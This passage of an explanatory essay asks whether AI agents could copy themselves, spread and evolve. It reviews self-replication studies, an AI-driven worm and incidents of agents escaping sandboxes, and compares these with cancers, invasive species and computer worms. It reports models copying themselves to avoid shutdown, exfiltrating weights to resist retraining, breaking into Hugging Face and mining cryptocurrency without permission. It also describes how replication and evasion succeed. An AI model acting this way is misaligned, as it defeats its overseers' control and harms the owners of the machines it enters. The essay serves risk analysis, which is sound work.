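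Hintze's work with tiny language models, each with only about 27,000 weights, comes closest to showing spreading as an evolved trait. Each model's only skill was writing out a text that served as its genome. The software ran this text as a program, which trained a new model to write the same text. The models' occasional writing errors were the mutations. Each of the 100 places in the population had the same computing budget, and whatever a model did not use in training went into producing offspring.

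The share of a model's offspring that were exact copies rose from 5.5 percent at the start to 92 percent after 16 generations. Two mutations explained the improvement. Each deleted a line break, which disabled two instructions and by luck made the next model train better. All 88 working models in the final generation carried both mutations. Selection between models made them much better at reproducing, although they had no understanding of reproduction.

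In an earlier version, Hintze chose parents by how few resources they used to reproduce, whether or not their offspring worked. A broken mutant that barely trained its offspring was chosen for 99 of the 100 parent slots, and the population died out in the next generation.

Hintze also followed single lines of descent for longer and found that whatever did not affect survival tended to decay. One line carried 100 such facts. After 300 steps, 26 of them contained errors, and the model could answer only 84 of the 100 questions. A safety rule in an agent's prompt might decay in the same way if agents that lost it survived just as well. But the rule might last longer than the facts did, because a large model that rewrites a prompt can interpret the rule and preserve it.

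These models ran in a sealed sandbox with no network access, and they could not take computing power from anyone. We can therefore infer little from their success about whether a large agent could evolve to spread across other people's machines. The most direct test would be to release self-copying agents outside a sandbox, which Boudry and his critics both want to ban.

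## How far can AI systems copy themselves and spread today?

Large language models have an advantage over Hintze's tiny models, because installing software on another computer is a routine task for an agent that can write code and run commands. How far such an agent could spread depends largely on which part of it has to move.

### Weights, text files and personas

A model's weights are by far the largest thing to copy. Those of Qwen3.5-122B, a model that anyone can download, take up about 119 gigabytes, and uploading them from a home connection at 10 megabits a second would take about 26 hours. Running them requires two high-end GPUs, the chips that do most AI computing. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) puts the rent for these at $5 to $8 an hour. Once the copy is running, though, no AI company can switch it off.

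An agent that uses a company's model over the internet needs to copy only its text files. For OpenClaw, a popular open-source agent, these total about 50 kilobytes, less than a two-millionth of the size of those weights, and would take 0.04 seconds to send over the same connection. The copy can run on a cheap server, but it stops working if the company cuts off access to the model. In *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention*, Pan, Dai and colleagues (2025) therefore chose models they could run on their own machines.

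A persona, the character a chatbot adopts in conversation, can spread as a prompt that one person posts and another pastes into a chat window. Copying it takes almost no effort, but a person has to do it every time.

| What moves | Size | What a copy needs | Who can stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | From under 1 GB to hundreds of GB | A machine powerful enough to run them | The owner of each machine |
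| An agent's text files | About 50 KB | A cheap server and paid access to a model | The hosting company or the model's provider |
| A persona | A prompt | A willing user and a chatbot | The user or the chatbot's provider |

The routes can overlap. If a model's weights are public, an agent can send a small file to another machine and download the weights there. Some agents in Air and colleagues' tests did this without anyone suggesting it.

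### Copying with the door open

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) began by testing the separate skills that self-replication would require. Its *RepliBench*, released in 2025, covers four: obtaining the model's weights, setting them up on new machines, acquiring money or computing power, and keeping a copy running outside human control. In 15 of the 20 task groups, the best model had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts. On the hardest versions of the tasks, this fell to 9 of the 20 groups.

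Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues built a benchmark for self-replication. The models they tested were good at renting computers and handling cryptocurrency, but all failed an identity check of the kind that banks use, and they struggled to set up lasting copies or get model weights past realistic defences. The researchers concluded that the models posed no credible threat of self-replication but were improving rapidly. According to Air and colleagues, AISI later measured a rise in this capability from 5 percent in 2023 to 60 percent in 2025.

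RepliBench tests the component tasks of self-replication. A model that fails them probably cannot copy itself, but passing them all does not show that it can, because the model may still fail to carry them out in sequence.

Pan and colleagues tested the whole sequence by connecting 32 models to the same agent software and telling each to start a new running copy of itself on a second machine. Each system had ten tries, with a limit of 40 minutes or two hours depending on the size of the model. A try succeeded if the copy was running and answered a message. Eleven systems succeeded at least once. The two best each succeeded seven times out of ten, which is compatible with a true rate from about 40 to 90 percent. One of the successful models had only about 14 billion parameters, few enough to run on a good personal computer.

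The instructions included the credentials for the second machine, which already had a suitable GPU. These systems showed that they could move and install themselves, but they did not have to find, pay for or break into a computer.

### Copying by breaking in

Air and colleagues, at the research group Palisade Research, removed part of this help in May 2026. Their agents had to enter a second machine through a flaw in a web application, install a model there and check that it answered. The results depend on how one counts runs in which the model refused to take part:

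| Model doing the work | Weights it installed | Success when it did not refuse | Success in all runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | Its own | 19% | 7% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | Its own | 33% | 27% |
| GPT-5.4 | Qwen3.5-122B's | 33% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Qwen3.5-122B's | 81% | 72% |

Claude had no access to its own weights, so the 81 percent figure measures how often it installed a weaker model, Qwen, rather than copying itself. If that model had then tried to copy itself, it would have succeeded at Qwen's rate. The best result for a model that copied itself is 33 percent.

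Still, the necessary skills are improving quickly. Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded in 81 percent of its runs, up from 6 percent for Claude Opus 4, which was released nine months earlier. An outside expert quoted in Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* thought this pace was the really new finding. Stronger models have appeared since the tests, so the rates probably understate what the best systems can now do.

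A copy matters more for evolution if it can make further copies. When Air and colleagues started copies of Qwen3.5-122B against a second target, 9 percent of the runs without refusals succeeded, as did 6 percent against a third target. At these rates, a line of copies that got one attempt at each step would complete all three about once in 1,000 tries. A line that could retry would succeed much more often. In a separate demonstration, the smaller Qwen3.6-27B copied itself in turn to three more machines, across three continents, in 2 hours and 41 minutes. The researchers gave one instruction at the start, and each copy passed it to the next.

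A population of such copies grows only if each one leaves, on average, more than one working successor before someone removes it. At a success rate of 33 percent, each copy would need to make just over three attempts on targets as weak as those in the test. Each copy took 30 to 60 minutes to make, and companies typically take ten days to notice an intruder, so there would be enough time for these attempts.

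A shortage of suitable targets would limit spread much more than time would. Each test machine had a simple flaw and none of the usual defences, and the agents did not have to find their targets. Few servers on the open internet have both the necessary GPUs and a flaw that these models could exploit. Air and colleagues think finding such servers is probably the main obstacle.

*AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) describes a test, on a more varied network, of a worm, which is malicious software that copies itself from computer to computer. Older worms carried a fixed list of flaws to exploit, but this one, built mainly at the University of Toronto, uses a language model to devise a separate attack on each machine. The researchers ran it 15 times, for seven days each, on an isolated network of 33 machines in which they had planted common weaknesses.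 It copied itself to an average of 20.4 machines, or 61.8 percent of the network, and the longest line of copies reached seven generations.

The worm installed its language model only on machines with a GPU. Copies on weaker devices, such as household gadgets, sent their queries to those machines, so the worm could spread to devices that could not run the model themselves. These copies depended on the GPU machines much as an OpenClaw agent depends on a company's model.

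The Toronto worm is stronger evidence of spreading than the Palisade tests because it had to find its own way through the network. But its designers built it to spread and wrote special software to compensate for the model's weaknesses, and every machine had a flaw for it to find. The worm shows that people could release a capable AI replicator, but it doesn't show an ordinary agent turning into one.

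### Small models on household devices

Many homes contain a smart television or a similar cheap computer, though few contain a data-centre GPU. In *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* (October 2026), Anthropic researchers Zhou and Freeman estimate that small models may be months away from being able to spread through such devices. They expect such a replicator to be slow but hard to shut down, because it would have no central point to switch off.

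Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices*, describes one experiment that tested whether the hardware is good enough. The researchers divided a 26-billion-parameter model among 15 Android TV boxes that cost about $55 each. Together the boxes produced 0.39 tokens a second, so a 500-token answer would take about 21 minutes.

Another experiment tested whether an agent could spread across eight cloud computers that imitated Android devices. Starting on one, the agent had to find the others, copy itself to them and set up a working model on each. Among the openly available models, only GLM-5.2, which is larger than the household models, completed every step. It reached all eight devices in four of five trials. Smaller models could do many of the steps but made mistakes when they had to combine them.

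Combining steps is much harder than doing each one alone because the chances of failure accumulate. Suppose a task has ten steps and any mistake ruins it. A model that gets each step right 75 percent of the time will finish about 6 percent of its attempts, while one that gets each step right 95 percent of the time will finish about 60 percent. A modest gain in reliability at each step could turn a model that almost never copies itself into one that usually does. Zhou and Freeman project that small models will match GLM-5.2 on the self-copying task by the end of 2026 if they keep improving at the past rate.

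In *A language model on the computer that runs my lights*, Saxton (2026) ran a one-billion-parameter model on a cheap single-board computer and gave it a list of three devices it could control. The model wrote faster than Saxton could read and passed six of eight checks, but it issued a command for a garage light that was not on the list, which is the kind of mistake small models make. A model four times the size would not fit on the computer alongside its normal work.

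The software executive Gregory Kurtzer dismissed the Anthropic result, Nolan reports, objecting that the researchers' own software launched the agents, that the agents had instructions to spread, and that the target devices required no login. The last objection is the most serious, and Zhou and Freeman treat the result as an upper limit because of it. Many cheap devices are insecure, but we can't tell from the test how many of them an agent could enter. The objection about instructions is weaker, because anyone could write an instruction to spread and every copy could inherit it.

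If such a replicator worked, its slowness might not protect people for long. Zhou and Freeman expect the number of infected devices to double every few days. If it doubled every three days, one infected device would become about a million in two months, provided that vulnerable devices did not run out and nobody intervened.

The most relevant finding for evolution is that copies can inherit experience. When small models left notes for later copies, success at the setup task rose from 45 percent in the first generation to as much as 84 percent in later ones. The weights stayed the same, so the improvement came from passing on experience. This is adaptation rather than selection, because later copies did better by reading the notes, not because copies with poor notes died out. But the notes can vary and accumulate within a lineage.

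### Whether models try to copy themselves

In most of these tests, researchers told the model to copy itself, so the results measure ability rather than inclination. Air and colleagues report that AISI saw no spontaneous attempts at self-copying in its evaluations. Other researchers have seen attempts under special conditions. In further trials by Pan and colleagues, some systems, while working on an unrelated task, discovered a plan to shut them down and copied themselves first. Claude 3 Opus, an old model, tried to copy out its weights in 35 to 80 percent of trials after training on documents indicating that its developer would retrain it to comply with harmful requests.

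Carlsmith's argument depends on a system seeing a reason to copy itself, but a replicator only needs some cause of copying that its copies share. A sentence in a prompt is enough. In the demonstration across three continents, each copy received such a sentence from its predecessor, so none had to decide for itself that spreading would be useful.

### Agents that copy only their text

OpenClaw and Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, attracted a wave of interest from late January 2026. Moltbook is weak evidence of what agents do when left alone, because people could write posts themselves or tell their agents what to post, and readers could rarely distinguish those posts from ones that agents produced more or less spontaneously.

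A "personality self-replicator" is an agent of this kind that copies its text files to another server and starts a new agent there. Suppose a woman asks her agent to copy itself while she sleeps. The agent rents a server through her account, installs the free OpenClaw software, transfers its files and starts the copy. These steps are routine for current models. Nothing has gone wrong as long as she knows about the copy and can stop it, but copies that no one supervises are a concern.

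Those copies would need money for servers and for access to a model. People have already set up agents that try to cover their own costs by trading, doing small online jobs or issuing digital tokens. Many fail, but some bring in money. An agent that earned more than it cost to run could pay for copies, so its fitness would depend heavily on its profit. It might increase that profit through useful work, but also through scams or spam.

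Agents would vary easily because they edit their own files as they work, and a copy would keep the edits. Edits that made an agent slightly more likely to copy itself, or slightly better at staying in business, would become more common. The agents could also solve problems as they arose, so they would adapt deliberately as well as through selection. Computer viruses can't do this, and copying is much harder for models that have to move their weights.

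Companies have more ways to stop personality self-replicators than to stop systems running on stolen or public weights, because a hosting company can close a server and the model's provider can refuse service. These controls would be less effective if the agents switched to public models running elsewhere. Even then, the harm would probably resemble that of computer viruses, which are a constant expense but don't threaten civilisation. So far, the case that these agents could spread is based on how easy each step looks, not on measurements of how long an unsupervised agent can earn enough to cover its costs or how many copies it would make.

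### Personas that people pass on

Some text spreads even though the AI system cannot copy anything itself. *The Rise of Parasitic AI* (2025) describes how people who become attached to a chatbot persona post prompts that bring out a similar character in other people's chatbots. "Parasitic" here means that the persona persists through its host's effort. The term doesn't imply planning, any more than it does for Hendrycks's liver fluke.

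This copying happened among real users, but it is hard to tell how much of the resemblance between personas comes from copying. Millions of people use the same few models, and a model that tends towards a certain character may produce it independently in thousands of conversations. To show inheritance, a researcher would have to trace particular features from one prompt to the next. Showing selection would also require evidence that those features made some versions spread further.

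Users also choose what to repost, much as the simulated users in an earlier experiment chose which strategies to imitate. They may be unintentionally selecting for more appealing personas, which would be a small version of the problem with sycophancy. A provider can alter a persona everywhere at once by changing its model, which limits how independent the persona can become.

Text can spread between AI systems without a person passing it on. Guan and colleagues mention earlier work on self-replicating prompts aimed at AI email assistants, where the assistant sends the prompt onwards. The prompt still depends on software that other people run.

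### Agents that left their test environments

In the best-known escape of 2026, AI agents got out of an isolated test environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI was using the agents to test how well two of its models could exploit software flaws. Hugging Face announced the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI disclosed on 21 July that its models were responsible. *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026) reports that observers called it the first real-world case of AI escaping human control in this way, though the immediate consequences were limited.

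OpenAI attributes the attack to the models' attempts to solve the test. In *The real danger in OpenAI's Hugging Face hack* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), the cybersecurity professor Alan Woodward similarly says that the agent did what it was asked and found a way to cheat. OpenAI's summary describes an intrusion, which differs from reproduction because an agent can act on another company's computers without leaving a working copy of itself there.

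According to OpenAI, the agents had been communicating through an internal software store since May, which nobody had expected. A message could carry a useful trick from one agent to another, as the notes did in Zhou and Freeman's tests. But for the trick to be inherited in an evolving population, it would have to reach an agent's successors and affect how many successors they left in turn.

Selection may have contributed earlier, when OpenAI trained the models. In its report, OpenAI describes persistence as valuable but says it can amplify misalignment. If developers keep strengthening whatever makes models persist at hard tasks, the models' readiness to get around barriers could increase as a correlated trait. We cannot tell from the incident whether this happened. If it did, it resulted from selection directed by humans, not from competition among escaped agents.

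Other escapes also fall short of reproduction. Collins (2026), in *OpenAI hid AI agent hijacking of German wiki forum for weeks*, reported a second OpenAI incident in September, which the company called a "misalignment". Taking over a forum gives an agent a place to post text, but a population would need new agents that went on to do the same. Anthropic's Claude Mythos also got out of a sandbox, but Air and colleagues note that it did so without transferring its weights or replicating. Live Science mentions an experimental agent, described in December 2025 by researchers linked to Alibaba, that left its test environment and mined cryptocurrency without permission. Mining could one day pay for copies, but it does not itself create them.

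### Are Lewontin's conditions met?

The evidence is strongest for heredity. Copies in the Palisade tests ran the same weights and received the same instructions as their parents, and they could attack new machines, though less reliably. The notes in the Anthropic tests show that copies can also benefit from what earlier generations learned.

Variation is easy to introduce but has played little part in these tests. An exact copy of the weights adds none, as Hintze pointed out, and the researchers were not trying to make their agents evolve. Prompts are the most likely source of variation. In Air and colleagues' experiments, Qwen models often refused to take part, and whether they refused depended partly on the wording of the request. If copies rewrote the instructions they passed on, some versions would lead to fewer refusals than others.

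Such differences would directly affect reproductive success, because a copy that refuses to reproduce leaves no descendants. Selection would then favour wording that avoids refusals, even if no agent understood why it worked. Nobody has shown this in a population of self-copying language-model agents. The Toronto worm's seven generations show that lines of copies can last long enough for selection to begin, but not that later copies had heritable differences that helped them spread.

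As of December 2026, no known population of AI agents in the wild sustains itself, varies and evolves. In October, Zhou and Freeman wrote, "We don't yet have a full rogue replicator" (quoted by Saxton). The personas come closest to a varying population outside the laboratory, but they cannot sustain themselves without people.

The lack of sightings is stronger evidence that models are not copying their weights than that agents are not copying their text. A model that copies its weights between servers moves a lot of data and occupies expensive GPUs, so someone is likely to notice the bill. A 50-kilobyte agent on a rented server looks much like any other small program that uses a language model, so a few unsupervised copies could run for some time before anyone had a reason to look.

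## What do cancers, invasive species and computer worms show about unplanned spread?

AI agents are not yet known to be spreading and evolving by themselves, but tumours, toads, fungi and computer worms have all spread without any plan of their own. The same four questions apply to each: what passes from copy to copy, what varies, what stops or fails to stop the spread, and how much harm follows.

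### Selection inside a body

A cancer grows from the patient's own cells. Nowell (1976), in *The Clonal Evolution of Tumor Cell Populations*, argued that a tumour usually begins with a single cell that has partly escaped the body's control of growth. Its descendants make more genetic errors than normal cells do, and nearly all the resulting variants die because their metabolism works badly or the immune system destroys them. Occasionally a variant grows faster than the rest, and its descendants take over the tumour until an even faster variant appears.

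Some evidence that a tumour's cells share a single ancestor comes from women's cells, which have two X chromosomes but use only one. Normal tissue contains some cells that use one and some that use the other, but within a tumour, every cell typically uses the same one.

Naugler (2010), in *Population genetics of cancer cell clones*, estimates that a cancer goes through at least 40 cell generations, and thinks the true number may be in the hundreds because so many cells die. A few hundred generations are enough for several takeovers, even by variants with a 5 percent advantage.

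The cells that win these contests tend to harm the patient. They invade nearby tissue and spread to other organs, and some tumours stop needing a hormone they once depended on to grow. The cells also lose many of the specialised functions they performed for the body, much as Bostrom's uploads lose whatever does not help them compete.

Bodies have strong defences against cancer. Tissues evolved over a billion years to restrain cells that multiply out of control, according to *Clonal evolution*, a 2012 review. Contact with neighbouring cells helps limit a cell's growth, and cells repair their DNA, which reduces the variation available for selection. People with xeroderma pigmentosum, a rare inherited disorder that impairs DNA repair, develop many skin cancers. Despite these defences, cancer kills about ten million people a year.

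Selection within a tumour favours cells that divide faster, even if their growth eventually kills the patient and therefore the tumour. A cancer generally cannot outlive its host, as *Genome Sequencing and Analysis of the Tasmanian Devil and Its Transmissible Cancer* explains, so whatever its cells have evolved is lost and the next patient's cancer starts from normal tissue. An AI agent that evolved inside one company's systems and could not leave them would be limited in the same way. It might ruin that company, but it would not spread to others.

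### Cancers that left the body

Biologists know of eleven cancers whose living cells pass from one animal to another, in dogs, Tasmanian devils and bivalves (the group that includes clams).

The Tasmanian devils' cancer grows on the face and in the mouth, and spreads when the animals bite one another. It came from the cells of one female. People first recorded it in 1996, probably about ten years after it arose. *Complex associations between cancer progression and immune gene expression reveals early influence* reports that the devil population fell by 68 percent overall and by 82 percent in some places. In 2014, routine tests found a second contagious cancer, which came from a male. *The Origins and Vulnerabilities of Two Transmissible Cancers in Tasmanian Devils* calls the discovery entirely unexpected. Only 11 animals were known to have the second cancer.

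The first cancer still kills most of the devils that catch it, but some now live longer with it, and in a few the tumours have disappeared completely. Several studies found changes in genes linked to cancer and immunity within four to six generations, while another found no significant change across the genome. If the devils are evolving a defence, it has come after their population fell by two-thirds.

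A much older cancer in dogs does far less damage. It spreads mainly through mating. Every case descends from one dog that lived about 11,000 years ago according to *Mitochondrial genetic diversity, selection and recombination in a canine transmissible cancer*, or 4,000 to 8,500 years ago according to *Between the Devil and the Deep Blue Sea*. The tumour usually shrinks after three to nine months. *Immunology of naturally transmissible tumours* notes that it rarely kills, except in puppies and dogs with weak immune systems. In Britain it became rare as free-roaming dogs disappeared, and *Transmission of canine transmissible venereal tumour between two dogs* reports that chemotherapy usually clears the remaining cases.

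At least five times, the dog tumour has also replaced mitochondria, the structures that supply a cell with energy, with ones from the dogs it was living in. An AI agent that kept its text files but switched to whatever model it found on a new machine would be doing something similar, and its lineage could outlast any one model.

### Toads that evolved to travel

People brought cane toads to Queensland in 1935 to eat the beetles that were damaging sugar cane. The toads have been spreading across tropical Australia ever since, and they have sped up. Hudson, McCurry and colleagues (2016) report in *Constructing an Invasion Machine* that the toads advanced around 15 kilometres a year at first and 60 after eight decades.

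The speed increased because the fastest toads reach new ground first, mate there mostly with other fast toads, and pass on the tendency to move to their young. This can happen even if toads at the front have no more young than those farther back. *Increased rates of dispersal of free-ranging cane toads (Rhinella marina)* confirms that the Australian toads became more mobile, since toads in the species' native range and those introduced to Hawaii move around relatively little. The Australian toads' body shape changed less consistently. *It is lonely at the front* found that their legs became relatively shorter as they crossed Australia and then longer again at the front.

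Cane toads are poisonous, and many native predators die from eating them. *In the belly of the beast* describes severe losses of top predators, with further effects down the food chain. Ninety years after the toads were introduced, nobody has found a way to remove them from the Australian mainland.

Self-copying AI agents could go through the same sorting if they spread onto machines that no other agent had reached. The agents farthest from the starting point would descend from the quickest copiers, regardless of how well those copiers did anything else. A safety rule that slowed copying would become rarer at the front, even if agents with the rule were doing well behind it.

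### A parasite that can destroy its hosts

Boudry wrote in an essay that bat coronaviruses had evolved for virulence. A reader objected that selection usually works against harming the host, because a dead host can't spread the virus, and suggested that an AI closely tied to people would face similar pressures. Boudry accepted the correction.

The chytrid fungus, which attacks amphibians, is a less reassuring case. Scheele, Pasmans and colleagues (2019), in *Amphibian fungal panzootic causes catastrophic and ongoing loss of biodiversity*, linked the disease it causes to declines in at least 501 species, or 6.5 percent of all known amphibians. They counted 90 of these species as extinct or presumed extinct in the wild, and another 124 had lost more than 90 percent of their numbers. Only 12 percent of the 501 showed signs of recovery.

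The fungus can survive the extinction of a host species because it infects many others, some of which carry it without dying out, and because it persists in the environment. A parasite that lived only on that species would disappear with it. The fungus has also remained highly lethal to many amphibians.

Lambert, Womack and colleagues (2020) disputed the figure of 501 in *Comment on "Amphibian fungal panzootic causes catastrophic and ongoing loss of biodiversity"*, calling the data and methods behind it deficient. Many of the declines happened before anyone had identified the fungus, so Scheele's team often had to infer its role from the pattern of deaths. The team stood by the number in its *Response to Comment*. The critics agree that amphibian disease deserves attention, but dispute which species it has affected and how many.

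Most infected species have not died out. *Biodiversity is decimated by the cascading effects of the amphibian-killing chytrid fungus* reports that researchers found the fungus in 1,375 of the 2,525 species they sampled. Boudry's reader may well be right about what usually happens to a parasite tied to one host, but a parasite with many hosts can wipe out some of them and survive in the others. An AI agent that could run on anyone's computer could likewise keep running after destroying any particular company, or even any particular country.

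*Chytridiomycosis Outbreak in a Chilean Giant Frog (Calyptocephalella gayi) Captive Breeding Program* describes at least five major lineages of the fungus and attributes its global spread mainly to trade in live amphibians, especially the North American bullfrog. Amphibian declines peaked in the 1980s, but scientists did not discover the fungus until 1998. They still have no proven way to control the disease in the wild.

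### Most introductions fail

Cane toads and the chytrid fungus are famous because they succeeded. A rule of thumb, the "rule of tens", holds that about a tenth of introduced species establish themselves and a tenth of those become pests, or about one in a hundred. Species released to control weeds are an exception, according to *What Magnitude Are Observed Non-Target Impacts from Weed Biocontrol?* They establish themselves 61 percent of the time, partly because people release them in large numbers.

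Schmidt and Drake (2011), in *Time since Introduction, Seed Mass, and Genome Size Predict Successful Invaders*, followed 7,866 ornamental plants that people had grown in Hawaii since 1840. Of these, 5.3 percent had established wild populations, 1.8 percent had become weeds and 0.5 percent were on the state's list of noxious species. Among the 815 plants that had been there for more than 80 years, the figures were 31, 11 and 3 percent, while only about 2.4 percent of the newer arrivals had established wild populations. The older plants may differ in other ways, such as how widely gardeners planted them, but a low success rate soon after introduction is poor evidence that a species is harmless.

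Deliberate release also makes a difference. *Alien Plants Introduced by Different Pathways Differ in Invasion Success* compared how plants had arrived in the Czech Republic with what became of them:

| How the plant arrived | Established in the wild | Became invasive |
|---|---|---|
| Deliberate release | 45.1% | 20.4% |
| Escape from cultivation | 25.9% | 7.7% |
| Contaminant of other goods | 17.2% | 5.2% |
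| Stowaway | 19.7% | 5.1% |

All such percentages are probably too high, since nobody records most of the species that arrive and die. *Diversity of introduced terrestrial flatworms in the Iberian Peninsula* makes this point about the rule of tens.

If AI agents behaved like introduced plants, almost all of those that escaped would disappear unnoticed. The number of survivors would still depend on the number of attempts, and people can make a million variants of a prompt far more easily than they can import a million species.

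### Worms that spread without evolving

Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, released one of the first internet worms in November 1988. The program was supposed to check whether a computer already had a copy, but Morris had it install itself anyway one time in seven, in case the computer was falsely reporting one. Copies piled up until the machines were too busy to do anything else. The usual estimate, which began as a rough guess, is that the worm reached 6,000 of the 60,000 computers then online. Administrators disconnected their machines, worked out how the program operated and removed it within days. Selection played no part, because the copies did not differ in any way that affected how well they spread. The damage came from Morris's misjudgement of how fast they would accumulate.

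The Slammer worm, in January 2003, spread too fast for such a response. In *Slammer Worm Dissection*, Moore, Paxson and colleagues (2003) found that the 376-byte worm infected at least 75,000 computers, and more than 90 percent of all vulnerable ones within ten minutes. Microsoft had released a fix for the flaw months earlier, but many owners had not installed it. Administrators began blocking the worm's traffic within an hour, which eased the load on the network but did not limit the spread, because almost every vulnerable machine was already infected.

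The number of infected machines at first doubled every 8.5 seconds, according to the same team's *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm*. At that rate, one infected machine would have become 75,000 in less than two and a half minutes. Slammer took longer because its copies competed for the same network capacity and kept trying to infect machines that were already infected or immune. It carried no instructions to damage anything, but its traffic alone led to cancelled flights and put cash machines out of service.

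Slammer's author also made mistakes in the code that chose its targets, so any single copy could reach only part of the internet. Among living things, a mutant without such a fault might have outcompeted the rest, but every copy of Slammer had the same fault throughout the outbreak.

Later worms improved because people rewrote them. Conficker appeared in November 2008 and infected millions of Windows computers, including some in hospitals and armed forces. Each day, its copies checked a new list of 250 web addresses for instructions. When security companies and internet registries worked together to block those addresses, its creators wrote a version that generated 50,000 a day. The defenders still kept the creators from making much use of the infected computers, but many stayed infected for years because their owners never removed the worm.

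The malicious program Emotet came back after police seemed to have eliminated it. It began in 2014 by stealing bank details, and its operators later sold other criminals access to the computers it had infected. In 2018 the US government warned that cleaning up one infection could cost a state or local authority as much as $1 million. Police from several countries seized Emotet's servers in January 2021, and that April they used their control of the network to delete the program from infected machines. But there were still people who knew how to make more copies, and by November Emotet was spreading again with help from another criminal network called TrickBot.

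In the early 1990s, the computer scientist and ecologist Thomas Ray explained that worms do not improve by themselves because ordinary machine code is "brittle", meaning that a random change almost always stops a program from working. He wrote that worms were capable of self-replication, "but fortunately, not evolution".

Boudry regards viruses and worms as a natural experiment that has been running since the 1980s. They have had billions of machines to attack and have never come close to taking over the internet. This is good evidence that defenders can cope with a steady supply of new threats written by people, but much weaker evidence about evolving software. As Boudry mentions, some malware changes its appearance with each copy to avoid detection, but these changes do not improve its design.

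### Cheats that nobody wrote

*An Approach to the Synthesis of Life* (Ray, 1991) describes what happened in Tierra, the artificial world mentioned by Müller, Steels and Szathmáry. Ray wanted programs that could evolve, so he designed a computer language in which random changes were less likely to break them. He started Tierra with one program of 80 instructions that could only copy itself. The memory held 60,000 instructions, and when it filled up, the system removed old programs and those that made many errors. The system also introduced occasional copying mistakes.

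Parasites usually appeared within the first few million instructions, which took less than an hour on Ray's laptop. One arose when a single error in the 42nd instruction turned the marker for the start of the copying routine into the marker for the end of the program. The program then measured itself as only 45 instructions long, so its offspring lacked the copying routine. But programs in Tierra could read and run each other's code, though not overwrite it, so the offspring used a neighbour's routine. Because they were shorter, they reproduced faster than the neighbour.

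The parasites could not take over completely. When full-length programs became scarce, most parasites had no copying routine within reach and died out, and the full-length programs recovered. Some programs of 79 instructions evolved resistance, and a parasite of 51 instructions evolved a way around that resistance. Other programs captured the processors of parasites that tried to use them and drove the parasites extinct. Their descendants came to depend on neighbours of the same kind to reproduce, and a cheat of 27 instructions then exploited that cooperation. "I had no idea that Tierra would get all these different types," Ray told the University of Delaware Messenger.

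The parasites sometimes stabilised the mix of programs. Ray put 20 sizes of self-copying program together with mutation switched off, and only eight remained after 30 million instructions. When he repeated the run with a parasite, 16 sizes remained, including the parasite.

Tierra harmed no one, and Ray designed it so that it could not. He explains in *Evolution, Ecology and Optimization of Digital Organisms* that programs evolving directly on a real computer might be hard to eradicate because their code would keep changing, so he ran them on a simulated machine, where they were only data. The experiment is the clearest precedent for Hendrycks's claim that exploitation can arise in software without anyone intending it. But the exploitation depended on an environment that let programs use one another's code freely, and different rules might have made it impossible.

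### Which limits would hold for AI agents

Lack of variation was the main thing that kept worms from evolving, and it is the limit least likely to hold for AI agents. Changing a word in a prompt rarely stops an agent from working. Agents can also change themselves on purpose, whereas programs in Tierra changed only by accident. TechRadar's *Experts warn 'evolving AI is like an invasive species'* suggests that if one AI worked out how to escape control, every other AI could immediately learn how to do it. Separate agents have no automatic way of sharing what they learn, though notes in Zhou and Freeman's tests carried lessons from one generation to the next. If an agent copied its weights and text exactly, its copies would be as uniform as Slammer's, and defenders who could recognise one could recognise them all.

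Scarce resources should limit AI agents much more than they limited worms. Slammer needed only a few hundred bytes and a moment of a server's time, and no copy had to pay for GPUs or access to a model. But agents that earned money or found new machines could raise this limit. Tumours do this on a small scale when they release substances that make blood vessels grow towards them. Even a limited number of copies can also do serious damage, as when about 75,000 copies of Slammer stopped flights.

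People can defend themselves faster than frogs or Tasmanian devils, which have to evolve resistance while most of them die. A software company can send a patch to millions of machines in a day, and a model's provider can cut off every agent that relies on the model. These defences work only if people know about the problem and act. Slammer's victims had gone months without installing the patch, and the amphibian declines had peaked a decade or more before anyone knew the cause. Fast AI replicators would call for automatic defences, whereas the difficulty with slow ones would be noticing them.

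AI agents' dependence on people gives less protection than Butler's hope of kind machines suggests. The agents need electricity, chips and repairs, so an outbreak that wrecked the economy would eventually end itself, as a tumour does when it kills the patient, but the damage would already have happened. Agents that planned ahead might do less of this kind of harm, because they could see that they needed their hosts and hold back, but they would probably also be harder to remove.

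All of the worms had human help, and AI replicators may have it too. Plants that people released on purpose became invasive about four times as often as plants that arrived by accident, and Conficker and Emotet lasted partly because their developers kept working on them. The first AI agents to spread widely are therefore more likely to be built for that purpose, by someone who repairs them when they fail, than to escape from a company's systems by accident.

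## Could unplanned spread grow into lasting dominance?

The Conficker worm stayed on some computers for years without coming to dominate people. To do that, a population of AI agents would have to copy itself faster than people removed it, pay for or steal enough computing to keep growing, and reach a size or role from which people could no longer push it back. Meeting one of these conditions wouldn't ensure the others, since agents that were very good at copying themselves could still run out of money, and even agents with plenty of money could be easy to shut down.

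### Copying faster than people remove the copies

Epidemiologists describe an outbreak by its reproduction number, R, the average number of people each infected person infects. For AI agents, R is the average number of working copies an agent makes before someone removes it. This is the agent's fitness when people are trying to remove it. An agent that on average makes a working copy every ten days and lasts eleven days has an R of 1.1.

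A population with R above 1 grows on average, but a new lineage can still die out by chance while it has only a few members. If agents copy themselves and people remove them at steady rates, the number of copies each agent makes follows a geometric distribution. The chance that an agent leaves no copies is then 1/(1 + R), or about 48 percent when R is 1.1.

Let q be the chance that the whole lineage of one agent eventually dies out. This happens only if the lineage of every copy it makes also dies out, which for a geometric distribution gives

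q = 1 / (1 + R(1 − q))

The equation has two solutions, q = 1 and q = 1/R, and the smaller one is the probability that the lineage dies out. A lineage with R of 1 or less is certain to die out. One with R = 1.1 dies out with probability 1/1.1, or about 91 percent. *Risk factors for the evolutionary emergence of pathogens* (Alexander and Day, 2010) uses this kind of calculation to study how new diseases take hold.

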